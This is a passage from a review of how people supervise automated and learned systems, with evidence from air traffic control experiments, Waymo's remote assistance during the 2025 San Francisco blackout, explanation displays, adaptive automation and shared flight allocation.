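The study calls its method "human-in-the-loop", but the humans are assessors. No controller had to notice an agent's mistake and intervene, so the study does not test human takeover. The results are still relevant to takeover, because an agent that does not ensure separation may leave a supervisor less time when something unexpected happens. Testers can also switch off the simulator's wind for agents that can't handle it, but tests in still air would be a poor check on an agent that will later have to control traffic in a jet stream.

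### Automation that says it has solved the conflict

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) exposed controllers to automation that gave wrong information. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse handled a busy simulated sector, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. Technical problems made the data from three controllers unusable.

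For the first eight minutes, the controllers had several advanced tools, including a conflict solver that slightly changed the speeds of conflicting aircraft and put a clock symbol on their labels to mark them as managed. For the next eight, they had only ordinary tools. The advanced tools then returned for eight minutes, but with faults. The solver marked some aircraft as managed without solving their conflict, and the program that predicted conflicts further ahead displayed some that made no sense. The experimenters had scripted these faults, but a false "managed" symbol is much like a learned model's error because it looks exactly like a correct symbol.

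Every minute, a window prompted the controllers to rate their satisfaction with their handling of the traffic from 1 to 5, and the experimenters recorded how quickly the controllers answered. An expert rated their performance in each phase on the same scale. Sensors on the scalp recorded brain activity, from which the experimenters estimated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort.

None of these measures differed significantly between the three phases. Only 16 per cent of the controllers' worst moments occurred during the malfunctions, compared with 42 per cent in each of the other two phases. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation.

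The faults may have done harm that the experiment did not detect. The performance score was the expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating, then divided by the time she took to answer the pop-up question. The ratio of the ratings was 1 whether both people gave a 4 or both gave a 2. The score therefore rewarded modest self-ratings and quick answers as well as good control. The experimenters did not report how many unsolved conflicts the controllers caught, or when. All the controllers also did the phases in the same order, so practice could have offset the effect of the malfunctions. The experiment's main purpose was to develop a measure of controllers' mental state, and it did not establish whether people notice this kind of failure in time.

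### Robotaxis in a power cut

Driverless taxis provide evidence from learned systems in daily use. Waymo, the largest American operator, has staff who help its cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. A car's software sends them a query when its confidence is low, and it can accept or reject their answer.

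On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

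According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, lights had begun to fail by noon, at first without notable problems for the cars. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Meanwhile, a dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing.

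A team that is large enough on ordinary days can be overwhelmed in a blackout, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and the staff are busy about a third of the time. Then suppose 829 of the cars are in a blackout and each sends a new request after every five minutes of driving. The total rises to about 200 a minute, and a queue forms. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when the average wait reaches about three minutes. At any moment, about 300 of the 829 cars are then standing still.

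Only the numbers of cars and staff are real, and the 829 cars were not all on the road at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly. But the general problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. One person can help many cars if the cars need help at different times. Cars that run the same software are likely to need help in the same situations, so an unusual event can make hundreds of them need it at once. An air traffic service would face the same problem if one supervisor oversaw several sectors that all used the same predictor in the same unusual wind.

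Hiring more people would be expensive. In this example, 140 staff would prevent a queue, but on an ordinary day they would be busy less than a fifth of the time. According to KQED, Waymo told the city hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. It also enabled its cars to receive information about blackouts, so that they send fewer requests, and added an internal alert for sudden surges. The alert addresses a failure of supervision at a higher level, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

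The event that causes the requests may also cut the connection to the people who answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the same power cut disrupted mobile phone networks. A commentary from Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who help each car separately may therefore be unable to clear a jam.

In San Francisco, the cars at least signalled uncertainty and stopped. This arrangement offers no protection when the software is wrong but does not flag any uncertainty, because the car sends no request and nobody is watching. It also depends on the remote worker answering correctly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed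 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The investigation is still open, but the software's uncertainty was justified and the worker's answer removed it. When Markey's office later asked about remote assistance, all seven companies said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's report cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt this.

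### Was older automation any easier to understand?

A learned model may be no more opaque to the person on duty than the equipment it replaces. Controllers do not read the code behind a rule-based alert, and even engineers may not understand conventional equipment. The fault in the Washington Metro's track circuits took more than four years to diagnose, and the bug in FirstEnergy's alarm system took weeks.

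The difference matters more to engineers. Once they found that the British program had confused two points with the same code, they knew exactly which flight plans could trigger the fault and could write a check for them. Engineers who find that a learned predictor fails in still air can't easily tell which other conditions cause similar errors. They can run the model on millions of recorded or simulated flights and change the wind each time, which nobody could do with a worn track circuit, but these tests only find errors in conditions that someone thinks to test.

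A simple program could also check the learned model's predictions. In the wind example, it would compare each aircraft's predicted position with its radar position a minute or two later. After two minutes, the eastbound aircraft and all others on that route would be 2 miles behind their predicted positions. The program could warn the controller at that point, about five minutes before the predictor's own alert, to distrust all predictions for eastbound traffic.

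Learned models may also catch dangers that people miss. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes Aimee, a system that NATS has tested at Heathrow and that has also had trials at Singapore's Changi airport. It analyses airfield video and transcribed radio calls, and alerts the controller to possible conflicts. Such a monitor might have helped at LaGuardia, where the alarm could not track fire trucks without transponders but cameras might have shown them. This is speculative, because the article doesn't report how many dangers Aimee detects or how many false alarms it raises. Controllers could also come to depend on such a monitor, and Shem Malmquist, an airline pilot and instructor, warns in the article that people who depend on automation lower their guard.

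A monitor adds little if it fails in the same conditions as the system it checks, as NATS's backup computer did. Suppose a predictor misses ten conflicts in 1,000 and a learned monitor catches nine of those ten, leaving one undetected. Now suppose five of the ten occur in a rare wind that was also missing from the monitor's training data. If the monitor misses all five and still catches nine in ten of the others, an average of 5.5 conflicts go undetected. A monitor that uses cameras is less likely to share the predictor's failures than one trained on the same radar records.

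## Do explanations help supervisors notice and understand errors?

When a learned model's wrong answer looks right, an obvious remedy is to show the supervisor the information or reasoning behind it, which researchers call transparency or explanation. Experiments partly support this remedy, since people generally use automated advice more accurately when they can see more of that information or reasoning. In traffic control, however, the best evidence that a display helps people reject wrong advice comes from a display that showed the aircraft's heights, not the program's reasoning. The report of the experiment that tested explanations most directly on controllers mentions no wrong advice, so we can't use its results to judge whether explanations expose errors.

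### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation can persuade a supervisor to accept a correct recommendation she would otherwise have refused. It can also help her see that a recommendation is wrong. A display may provide one of these benefits without the other. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a study from the University of Western Australia, therefore distinguishes between rejecting correct advice and accepting incorrect advice.

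A single score for how accurately people use an aid combines the two. In the invented figures below, an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Effect of the explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Makes good advice acceptable | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 |
| Exposes bad advice | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
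| Makes all advice more persuasive | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 |

The explanation in the last row improves the score from 82 to 85, although the supervisor now lets 15 bad recommendations through instead of 10. If the aid were wrong only once in 1,000 recommendations, the score would measure almost nothing about how well she catches errors. Experimenters can answer our question only if the automation sometimes errs and they count how often people reject the wrong advice.

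### Five ways to explain one recommendation

In the earlier example of the crossing pair, the nearer airliner is flying east and the other north, and they are due to pass 2.8 miles apart. An aid recommends turning the eastbound aircraft 5 degrees left so that they pass 7.9 miles apart. But the turn would create a new conflict with a third airliner, which is flying at the same height near the new path. The third airliner's radar label correctly shows 35,000 feet, while the aid is using an old height of 33,000.

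The table shows several ways the aid might explain its recommendation in this case and whether each explanation would reveal the mistake.

| Form of explanation | What the controller would see | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Paths the program has tried, coloured green where they are safe and red where they lead to a conflict | No, the new path is green because the program uses the old height |
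| Stated reason | "Smallest turn that keeps the pair 7 miles apart; no other traffic at this height" | Yes, if she compares the second half with the labels |
| Alternatives considered | A 10-degree right turn, which gives 7.3 miles, or a descent of 1,000 feet | No, but it offers other options if she already has doubts |
| Displayed uncertainty | "98 per cent chance of safe separation" | No, unless the calculation allows for old data |
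| Safe manoeuvring space | A dial with headings 088 to 097 in red, because they would bring the pair within 5 miles of each other | No, if the dial also uses the old height |

A detailed explanation can therefore repeat the error in a more convincing form. The stated reason is useful here because it includes an assumption the controller can check on her own screen. The explanation "Smallest turn that keeps the pair 7 miles apart" would have been true but would not have helped her.

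If instead the aid had the right height but had failed to check the third aircraft, a simple geometric program that drew the safe manoeuvring space from the same data would colour the recommended heading red. A display can expose an error only if it uses different data or a different calculation from the part that failed.

Displaying a prediction's assumptions can also help a controller diagnose an error. In the earlier example of the missing jet stream, the system predicted that the eastbound aircraft would speed up to 9 miles a minute. If the display put that figure next to the aircraft's actual speed of 8, the controller could see that the prediction was wrong and why, which would warn her about the other eastbound flights. However, an engineer can't simply print out a learned model's reasoning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues,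 2025) distinguishes a transparent system, whose workings people can inspect directly, from one that needs a separate method to produce reasons or pictures after the fact. Such a method may give a reason that sounds sensible but does not match what the model computed.

Most of these forms of explanation also work only when the tool has made a recommendation. If the tool misses a conflict altogether, it produces no heat map or stated reason, and the controller still sees no alert. A display of the safe manoeuvring space could still help if it is available for every aircraft, not only those the tool has flagged.

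### Controllers who preferred no explanation

The European project ARTIMATION tested explanations on 21 people at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe 11 experts, most of them instructors, and ten students about to start work at a control centre. (The paper's abstract gives ten experts and 11 students, but its method section and the later paper by Cartocci and colleagues both give the other figures.)

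The aid was a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a set of possible solutions and repeatedly alters and recombines them, favouring the best. It scored each solution by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft had to fly and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. Participants saw its recommendations in three versions:

- The "black box" showed the recommended routes, the instructions in order and the closest distance between the aircraft.
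- The heat map added green and red areas for the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and a last-chance solution in case the controller delayed.

In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, studied the recommendation for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the solution they would use. They then answered questions about how well they understood the recommendation and whether they agreed with it.

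Experts found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard, and in interviews all 11 preferred it because it was simple and let them decide faster. Of the ten students, six favoured the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Overall, participants also understood the black box better than the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Hurter and colleagues concluded that explanations are not always necessary, and advised against showing them when a controller has to decide quickly.

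This is a reasonable conclusion about acceptance, but the paper describes no scenario in which the algorithm's advice was wrong. A controller who receives only good advice has no errors to catch, so reading explanations just takes up her time, and she would naturally prefer the shorter version. Even the black box showed how close the aircraft would come to each other, which is probably the most important thing to know about a proposed solution.

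The interviews suggest how participants might have treated bad advice. Experts tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own and to assume theirs was better. Students gave the two equal weight and, when the solutions differed, reported more often than experts that they had begun to doubt their own. This doubt could have led them to accept a wrong recommendation. The experts' scepticism would have protected them better, but it would also have led them to reject some good advice.

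### What the brain measurements add

Cartocci and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment, comparing only the black box and the heat map. Participants had worn headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers used these recordings to calculate an index of mental workload. The index is the strength of theta, a slow rhythm at the front of the head, divided by the strength of alpha, a faster rhythm further back. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall as people work harder.

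The index was lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034). This effect was similar for experts and students, but small compared with the differences between people, which by our calculation accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation. Students were more willing than experts to use either version of the aid, and expected it to help their performance more.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that the heat map made the recommendation easier to understand, which could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions. That may be right, but participants would also have worked less hard if the coloured areas had persuaded them to accept the recommendation without examining it. These two possibilities have opposite implications for safety, and the experiment can't distinguish them because Cartocci and colleagues didn't measure speed, accuracy or errors, and don't describe any wrong advice.

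The two papers also differ on which version participants preferred. Both combined answers to the same two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. Hurter and colleagues reported significantly higher ratings for the black box than for the heat map, while Cartocci and colleagues reported significantly greater willingness to use the heat map. Neither paper explains the difference. Neither result is a good basis for choosing a control room display, and the papers are not two independent studies, since they describe the same 21 people.

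### When the advice was wrong

In Fitri Trapsilawati's experiments in Singapore, which Wickens described in his NASA talk, the aid did eventually give wrong advice when it recommended sending an aircraft towards a third one. Half of the 48 participants also had a vertical situation display, which shows the traffic from the side. An ordinary radar screen shows it from above and gives heights only as numbers, so a controller has to work out the vertical picture in her head.

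The side view reduced the effect of the aid's first failure and also slightly improved routine performance. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", because giving the person more of the work would also reduce the effect of failures but sacrifice some of the benefit of automation. In a related conference paper, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) reported that both novices and professional controllers benefited from the aid and the side view, even when the aid was imperfect.

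This is the most relevant evidence that a display can help controllers catch wrong advice, but it is limited evidence that explanations do. Wickens's definition of transparency includes both a clear picture of the raw data the automation uses and an account of what the automation is doing and why. The side view is transparent only in the first sense. It let the controller see that another aircraft was in the way, but it did not show why the aid had chosen a climb. The view would have been useful even without automation, and it would have been misleading if the heights had been wrong.

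The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Each person can have only one first failure, so the comparison involves at most 24 responses with the side view and 24 without. If three people in a group had acted differently, its success rate would have changed by 12.5 percentage points. Wickens attributes the benefit to better situation awareness, which the experimenters measured with questions such as how high one aircraft was relative to another. Awareness improved with the side view, but it improved more with a perfectly reliable aid than with one that failed. Participants may therefore have caught the bad advice because the third aircraft was easy to see when they looked, not because they were more aware of the traffic throughout.

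Trapsilawati, Chen and Wickens (2021) published this work in full in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*. The experiments did not test failures of tools that only detect conflicts. Such tools give no recommendation that would prompt the controller to look at the side view, so the benefit might be smaller.

Experiments at the University of Western Australia varied how much of an automated system's reasoning people could see. In several of them, participants managed a group of uninhabited vehicles and agreed or disagreed with the system's advice about which one to send on a mission. In one of these experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that people used the automation more accurately when they could see more of its reasoning, and their correct decisions were faster. This suggests that reading an explanation need not slow people down, perhaps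 because they no longer have to collect the same facts elsewhere on the screen.

These results are encouraging for a traffic manager reviewing proposed routes, because she also has to accept or refuse a recommendation. They apply less well to a controller handling a dozen aircraft, who may have to notice an error while attending to something else. People can also use advice more accurately overall without rejecting more of the wrong advice, as the table of invented scores shows.

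Reviews of transparency research have generally linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. One such review, of experiments on awareness, workload and performance, is part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The dissertation also reports tests with an autonomous collision-avoidance system for ships. Transparency affected people's situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload, and van de Merwe concluded that it is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

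In one of these tests, described in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the information the system displayed. This is useful evidence because navigators must understand what a system plans to do before they can judge whether it is wrong. But a navigator may understand that the system plans to pass behind a ferry and still not realise that the system's estimate of the ferry's speed is wrong.

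### Reading time and misplaced trust

Controllers in the Toulouse experiment worried that they would need extra time to analyse explanations and check the recommendation. They also said the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen, and the storyboard could cause cognitive tunnelling, in which a person focuses on one thing and loses track of everything else.

Reading an explanation for 30 seconds would cost as much time as the 30-second check in the earlier example of the head-on airliners, which made roughly one more response in ten come too late when the pair first became visible at 80 miles. To be worthwhile, the explanation would have to prevent wrong decisions in about one case in ten, which is impossible if the aid is wrong only once in 100. At 120 miles, the extra 30 seconds would cost almost nothing. (This assumes that a late response is as bad as a wrong one.)

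The controller could avoid most of this burden by opening an explanation only when she wants one, as many participants in Toulouse suggested. Cartocci and colleagues describe supporting research by Fennedy and others, which found that controllers value explanations most when they have to document a decision or when their own judgement differs from the aid's. When the controller and the aid agree, an explanation is often unnecessary and may add to her workload.

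A supervisor asks for an explanation only if she already suspects something or has worked out her own solution. Someone who accepts recommendations out of habit will rarely open one, although she may need it most. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared letting participants choose the level of detail with fixing it at low or high. More transparency again made people more accurate, but letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it. This doesn't rule out explanations on request, but it gives designers little reason to expect that people will ask for them at the right moments.

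Explanations can also increase trust in bad advice. In our example, the green path on the heat map would look like a second reason to make the turn, although it is based on the same outdated height. Some controllers in Toulouse warned more generally that controllers who trust a conflict-resolution aid may carry out its suggestions without checking them. The experiment found no significant difference in trust between the three versions, but it was small, and each participant took part for less than two hours. Its results don't show what would happen after a year in which explanations had nearly always accompanied good advice.

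Hurter and colleagues considered explanations more promising in training, where reading time is not a problem. Trainees could learn how an algorithm chooses its solutions and then work with the plainer display. Training would help most if it also covered the conditions in which the algorithm fails. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, found something similar in workshops where people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants often examined every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and use them to look for mistakes. A controller who knows that a predictor does badly in still air could likewise concentrate on eastbound traffic when the jet stream moves away.

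### Advice in the controller's own style

Another approach is to give advice that needs less explanation. In *Strategic Conformance* (2017), Westin studied automation that adapts to the individual controller, so that its solution to a conflict resembles the one they would have chosen. Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn also considered this personalisation together with transparency in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016).

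Controllers have individual styles. One may usually turn the second aircraft behind the first, while another prefers to change an aircraft's height. Hurter and colleagues summarise earlier work in which controllers from seven nations largely agreed on general principles, such as moving as few aircraft as possible. But Westin's review of an earlier European project found that controllers were more consistent with themselves than with one another, particularly in their choice of manoeuvre. An aid that always offers the same standard solution will therefore look odd to some controllers, even when the solution is safe.

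The experts in Toulouse were reluctant to accept solutions that were not their own, and one feared that he could not recover quickly if such a solution went wrong. Familiar advice would address this fear, because a controller who recognises the plan already knows what should happen next and may notice sooner if it doesn't. Hurter and colleagues concluded that controllers could be more willing to accept advice that matches their own style, but the experiment did not vary how close the match was.

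Accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the controller judges them only by whether they look familiar. Before the aid adapts to her style, she rejects a quarter of them, 245 good and five wrong. Afterwards, she rejects only 5 per cent, 49 good and one wrong. She now rejects far fewer good recommendations, but she accepts 19 wrong ones instead of 15.

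A real controller would also consider whether the advice was safe, and might do so more easily with a familiar plan. But when an independent aid proposes something she would never have chosen, the surprise gives her a reason to check the traffic again, and sometimes she will find that she or the aid has missed an aircraft. An aid trained to imitate her removes that signal and may miss the same aircraft she does, for the same reason that NATS's backup computer failed on the same flight plan as the primary one. A safer design would let the aid learn which of several manoeuvres she prefers, but have a separate program, with its own source of heights and positions, check that each one is safe before the aid offers it.

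## Which ways of dividing the work keep supervisors able to intervene?

Explanations give a supervisor more information, but she is still watching a machine. Other remedies change her task. She might control part of the traffic herself, take back tasks when her attention drops, answer questions about the traffic, or practise on the tool's mistakes. Another option is to keep her task the same and add a machine that monitors her or the other tools. Researchers have tried most of these ideas, several of them with working controllers, but they usually measured preference, workload or brain activity, so there is little direct evidence on how often any of them helps a controller catch a silent failure in time.

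### Whole flights for the machine

Automation usually takes over one function at a time for all the traffic. A program first predicts every conflict, a later version also resolves them, and the controller does less and less with aircraft she is still responsible for. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a dissertation by de Rooij (2025), examines dividing the work by flight instead. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system in which a computer handles routine flights completely and the controller handles complex flights in the same airspace. Each flight has one owner, and the controller still detects and resolves conflicts every day, which should slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

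The centre needs a rule for deciding which flights to automate. In an early simulator experiment, Maastricht controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the program's suggestions. Most rejected dividing the work by area, with the machine in charge of one sector and the person in charge of the next. They preferred to divide flights by how much the aircraft interact, with the person keeping any that were likely to come near others.

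Software can apply such a rule only if it can score the complexity of a single flight. In another experiment, de Rooij added one flight at a time to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers to rate the added flight's complexity. Individual ratings differed, but controllers reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights, so one rule might suit everybody. In a final, more realistic experiment, allocation by interaction was slightly more efficient than a simpler rule based on traffic flows, and controllers preferred it.

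Sharing the airspace creates a new problem, which de Rooij calls a mixed conflict, where the machine directs one aircraft and the controller directs the other. Suppose the machine directs the eastbound airliner of our crossing pair and the controller directs the northbound one. If each tries to resolve the conflict by telling its own aircraft to descend 1,000 feet, both end up at 34,000 feet and the conflict remains.

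Mixed conflicts would be common if the allocation were random. If the machine and the controller each had six of twelve aircraft, 36 of the 66 possible pairs would be mixed, or 55 per cent. Allocation by interaction should produce fewer mixed conflicts, because aircraft likely to meet would mostly both belong to the controller. De Rooij concluded that the machine should also be able to give the same instructions as controllers and should use the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise the machine's plan for where an aircraft should go may differ from the controller's.

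The dissertation's main findings concern acceptance, workflow and efficiency, not whether a controller would notice the machine mishandling one of its flights. There is some reason to doubt that she would, because people in Parasuraman's engine-monitoring experiment neglected the automated task when they were busy with manual ones. A controller with six complex flights of her own may pay very little attention to the machine's six.

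On the other hand, the machine would handle flights that rarely come near anything else. If the machine stopped, most of them could probably continue safely for several minutes while the controller learned where they were. The danger is a flight that the software has wrongly scored as simple, because the controller has the least reason to look at it.

### Less automation when attention drops

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the shift. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that responds to the controller's brain activity. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic into and out of Munich, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute session. In the high-automation mode, a program sequenced the arrivals, sent most of the instructions and resolved conflicts. The controllers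 were to intervene only if aircraft risked losing separation.

Electrodes on the scalp recorded the controllers' brain rhythms, which software turned into a vigilance score. To calibrate the score, each controller first watched automated traffic for 15 minutes. The software learned to score recordings like those from the first five minutes near 1 and recordings like those from the last five near 0. Every five minutes during the adaptive session, the software checked the recent scores. If they were mostly low, it switched to a low-automation mode, and it switched back when they recovered.

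In the low-automation mode, the controllers accepted aircraft and gave speed and height instructions themselves. They also had a larger sector and answered questions about the traffic. An eye tracker followed where they looked, and the display highlighted any aircraft that flew 1.5 nautical miles (about 22 seconds at 240 knots) without the controller looking at it.

Each controller did one session with adaptation and one with constant high automation, in random order.

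| | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first five minutes to last five | 49.9% | 21.4% |

The differences in average score and in time at low vigilance were statistically significant. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test the difference in the last row.

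These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the same score both triggered the changes and measured their success. If the score reflects something other than vigilance, such as how much the controller moves the mouse, giving her more to do will raise it even if she is no better at noticing problems.

Separate eye-tracking results were ambiguous. In the adaptive session, controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner but made fewer separate glances per second. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpreted the fewer glances as more careful looking. They acknowledged that more glances could also be a sign of closer monitoring, so either result could have been read as supporting the system. Questionnaires on workload and wandering thoughts showed no significant differences.

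The experiment did not measure how well the controllers did their job. Di Flumeri and colleagues said this was impossible because full automation required no manual actions. But they could have hidden a failure in each session and timed how long controllers took to respond. They also pointed out that a session with randomly timed changes would show whether the brain signals add anything. If regular spells of manual work did just as well, a service could schedule them and do without the electrodes.

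The timing may also be a weakness. When a controller's attention score falls, the system gives her a larger sector and stops resolving conflicts for her. It still highlights aircraft that it predicts will come into conflict within the next minute, but if it has silently failed to detect a conflict, it will not highlight that pair, and she has to find them herself when she is least alert.

### Rules for who holds a task

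When tasks move between a controller and an automated assistant during a shift, the controller may believe the assistant is doing a task that the assistant is set to leave to the controller. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a European design named CODA that shows which of them is responsible for each task. The screen has a column for the controller and a column for the assistant, and cards for flights and tasks move between them when responsibility changes.

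CODA has three modes. In the manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the next, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. In the strongest mode, which resembles level 6 on the National Research Council's scale, it announces that it is taking over a task and proceeds unless the controller vetoes it. Veyrié and colleagues therefore limit CODA to minor tasks, such as a routine change of transponder code. The limit also depends on a task's purpose. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart, and it takes over no tasks for a flight in a suspected conflict.

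Three scores determine the mode. They represent the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's mental state, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high) both for now and for the near future. For each, CODA calculates

score = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × predicted rating

where *w* is the weight of the present, and it then uses the highest of the three scores. Suppose *w* is 0.5, traffic is medium now, and CODA expects it to become high. The traffic score is 2.5. If the other scores are lower and the invented thresholds for the two stronger modes are 2.2 and 2.8, CODA offers help but waits for approval. The score has to stay above a threshold for a set time before the mode changes, and has to fall below a lower one before it changes back. Without these delays, the mode could switch back and forth whenever an aircraft entered or left the sector.

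CODA and the Italian system may respond in opposite ways to the same controller. When her vigilance falls, the Italian system gives her more work. CODA combines workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance into one mental-state rating, and treats a worse state as a reason to give her less. Either response can be right, because an overloaded controller needs less work and a bored one needs more. But the system can't distinguish between them using a single rating that rises in both cases. Veyrié and colleagues describe a poor mental state as a reason for more help when traffic or tasks are also demanding. However, their formula uses only the highest score, so a drowsy controller with little traffic could lose even more of her work.

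Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French civil aviation school, helped shape the design in three workshops. In the last workshop, two of them reviewed a version that gave the controller five seconds to veto a takeover. They found this much too short and asked for 10 or 15 seconds. Even 15 seconds may be barely enough, because a single radio instruction and its readback took that long in our earlier example. The two controllers also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant started it, and to see mode changes about five minutes in advance.

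This is good advice on avoiding confusion, from people who know the job. But Veyrié and colleagues present it as a set of design requirements, not as proof that CODA improves performance. A supervisor can know who holds a task without knowing whether the holder is doing it correctly.

### Questions during the watch

A simpler way to keep a supervisor involved is to ask her about the traffic. In *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022), eight staff and students at Delft University of Technology supervised a fully automated sector with about 12 aircraft. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared in a box beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer. Easier questions were mostly about facts, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones required understanding the traffic or predicting it, such as whether a conflict would become critical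 in a given number of minutes.

The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision. An alarm sounded, the questions stopped, and the participants had to control the traffic by hand. They reported a jump in workload, but after 29 minutes of supervision the jump was smaller if they had been answering the harder questions. This fits Endsley and Kiris's account of why supervisors are slow to take over, because someone who has just worked out when two aircraft will meet has already done some of the work a takeover requires.

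The type of question made no significant difference to how well participants controlled the traffic afterwards. No aircraft lost separation in any condition, so the experiment could not show that the questions prevent such losses. With only eight participants, it could also have missed a moderate benefit on other measures, such as how long the collision alert was active. Every session included either harder or easier questions, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

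The alarm also meant that participants did not have to notice the failure themselves. Questions might help supervisors catch silent failures by directing them to the right aircraft, but this would be mostly luck. With 66 pairs of aircraft and one question every 100 seconds, covering every pair would take 110 minutes. Software that selected the questions from its own predictions would do no better, because those predictions would not include the conflict it had missed.

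Some participants found the questions annoying, and some guessed answers to the harder ones because the wording was unclear. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool is probably too distracting for a real control room and may be more useful in training.

### Checking tools and practice with failures

Another option is to give supervisors a quick way to check the automation when they want to. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied one such tool, the range-and-bearing line. The controller draws a line between two aircraft on the radar screen and reads off the distance and direction from one to the other.

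For the crossing pair, the line would first show 116 miles, with the northbound aircraft at a bearing of 136 degrees from the eastbound one. Five minutes later it would show 60 miles and 138 degrees. When the distance between two aircraft shrinks but the bearing hardly changes, they are on course to pass very close or collide. The controller can therefore find this conflict without the prediction tool, although she still has to compare their altitudes.

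It is hard to know when to check. At five seconds a pair, checking all 66 pairs once would take five and a half minutes, and the traffic would have changed by the end. A controller therefore has to choose which pairs to check, and if she chooses only those the automation has highlighted, she will not check the one it missed. Regular checking also uses up the time that automation is supposed to save. One CODA instructor said, "You don't want to lose time by checking."

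Training can make people check an automated aid's advice more thoroughly. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a simulated process-control task with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could look up the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training verified its advice more thoroughly than the others, although participants in general still checked less than they should have. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked the least.

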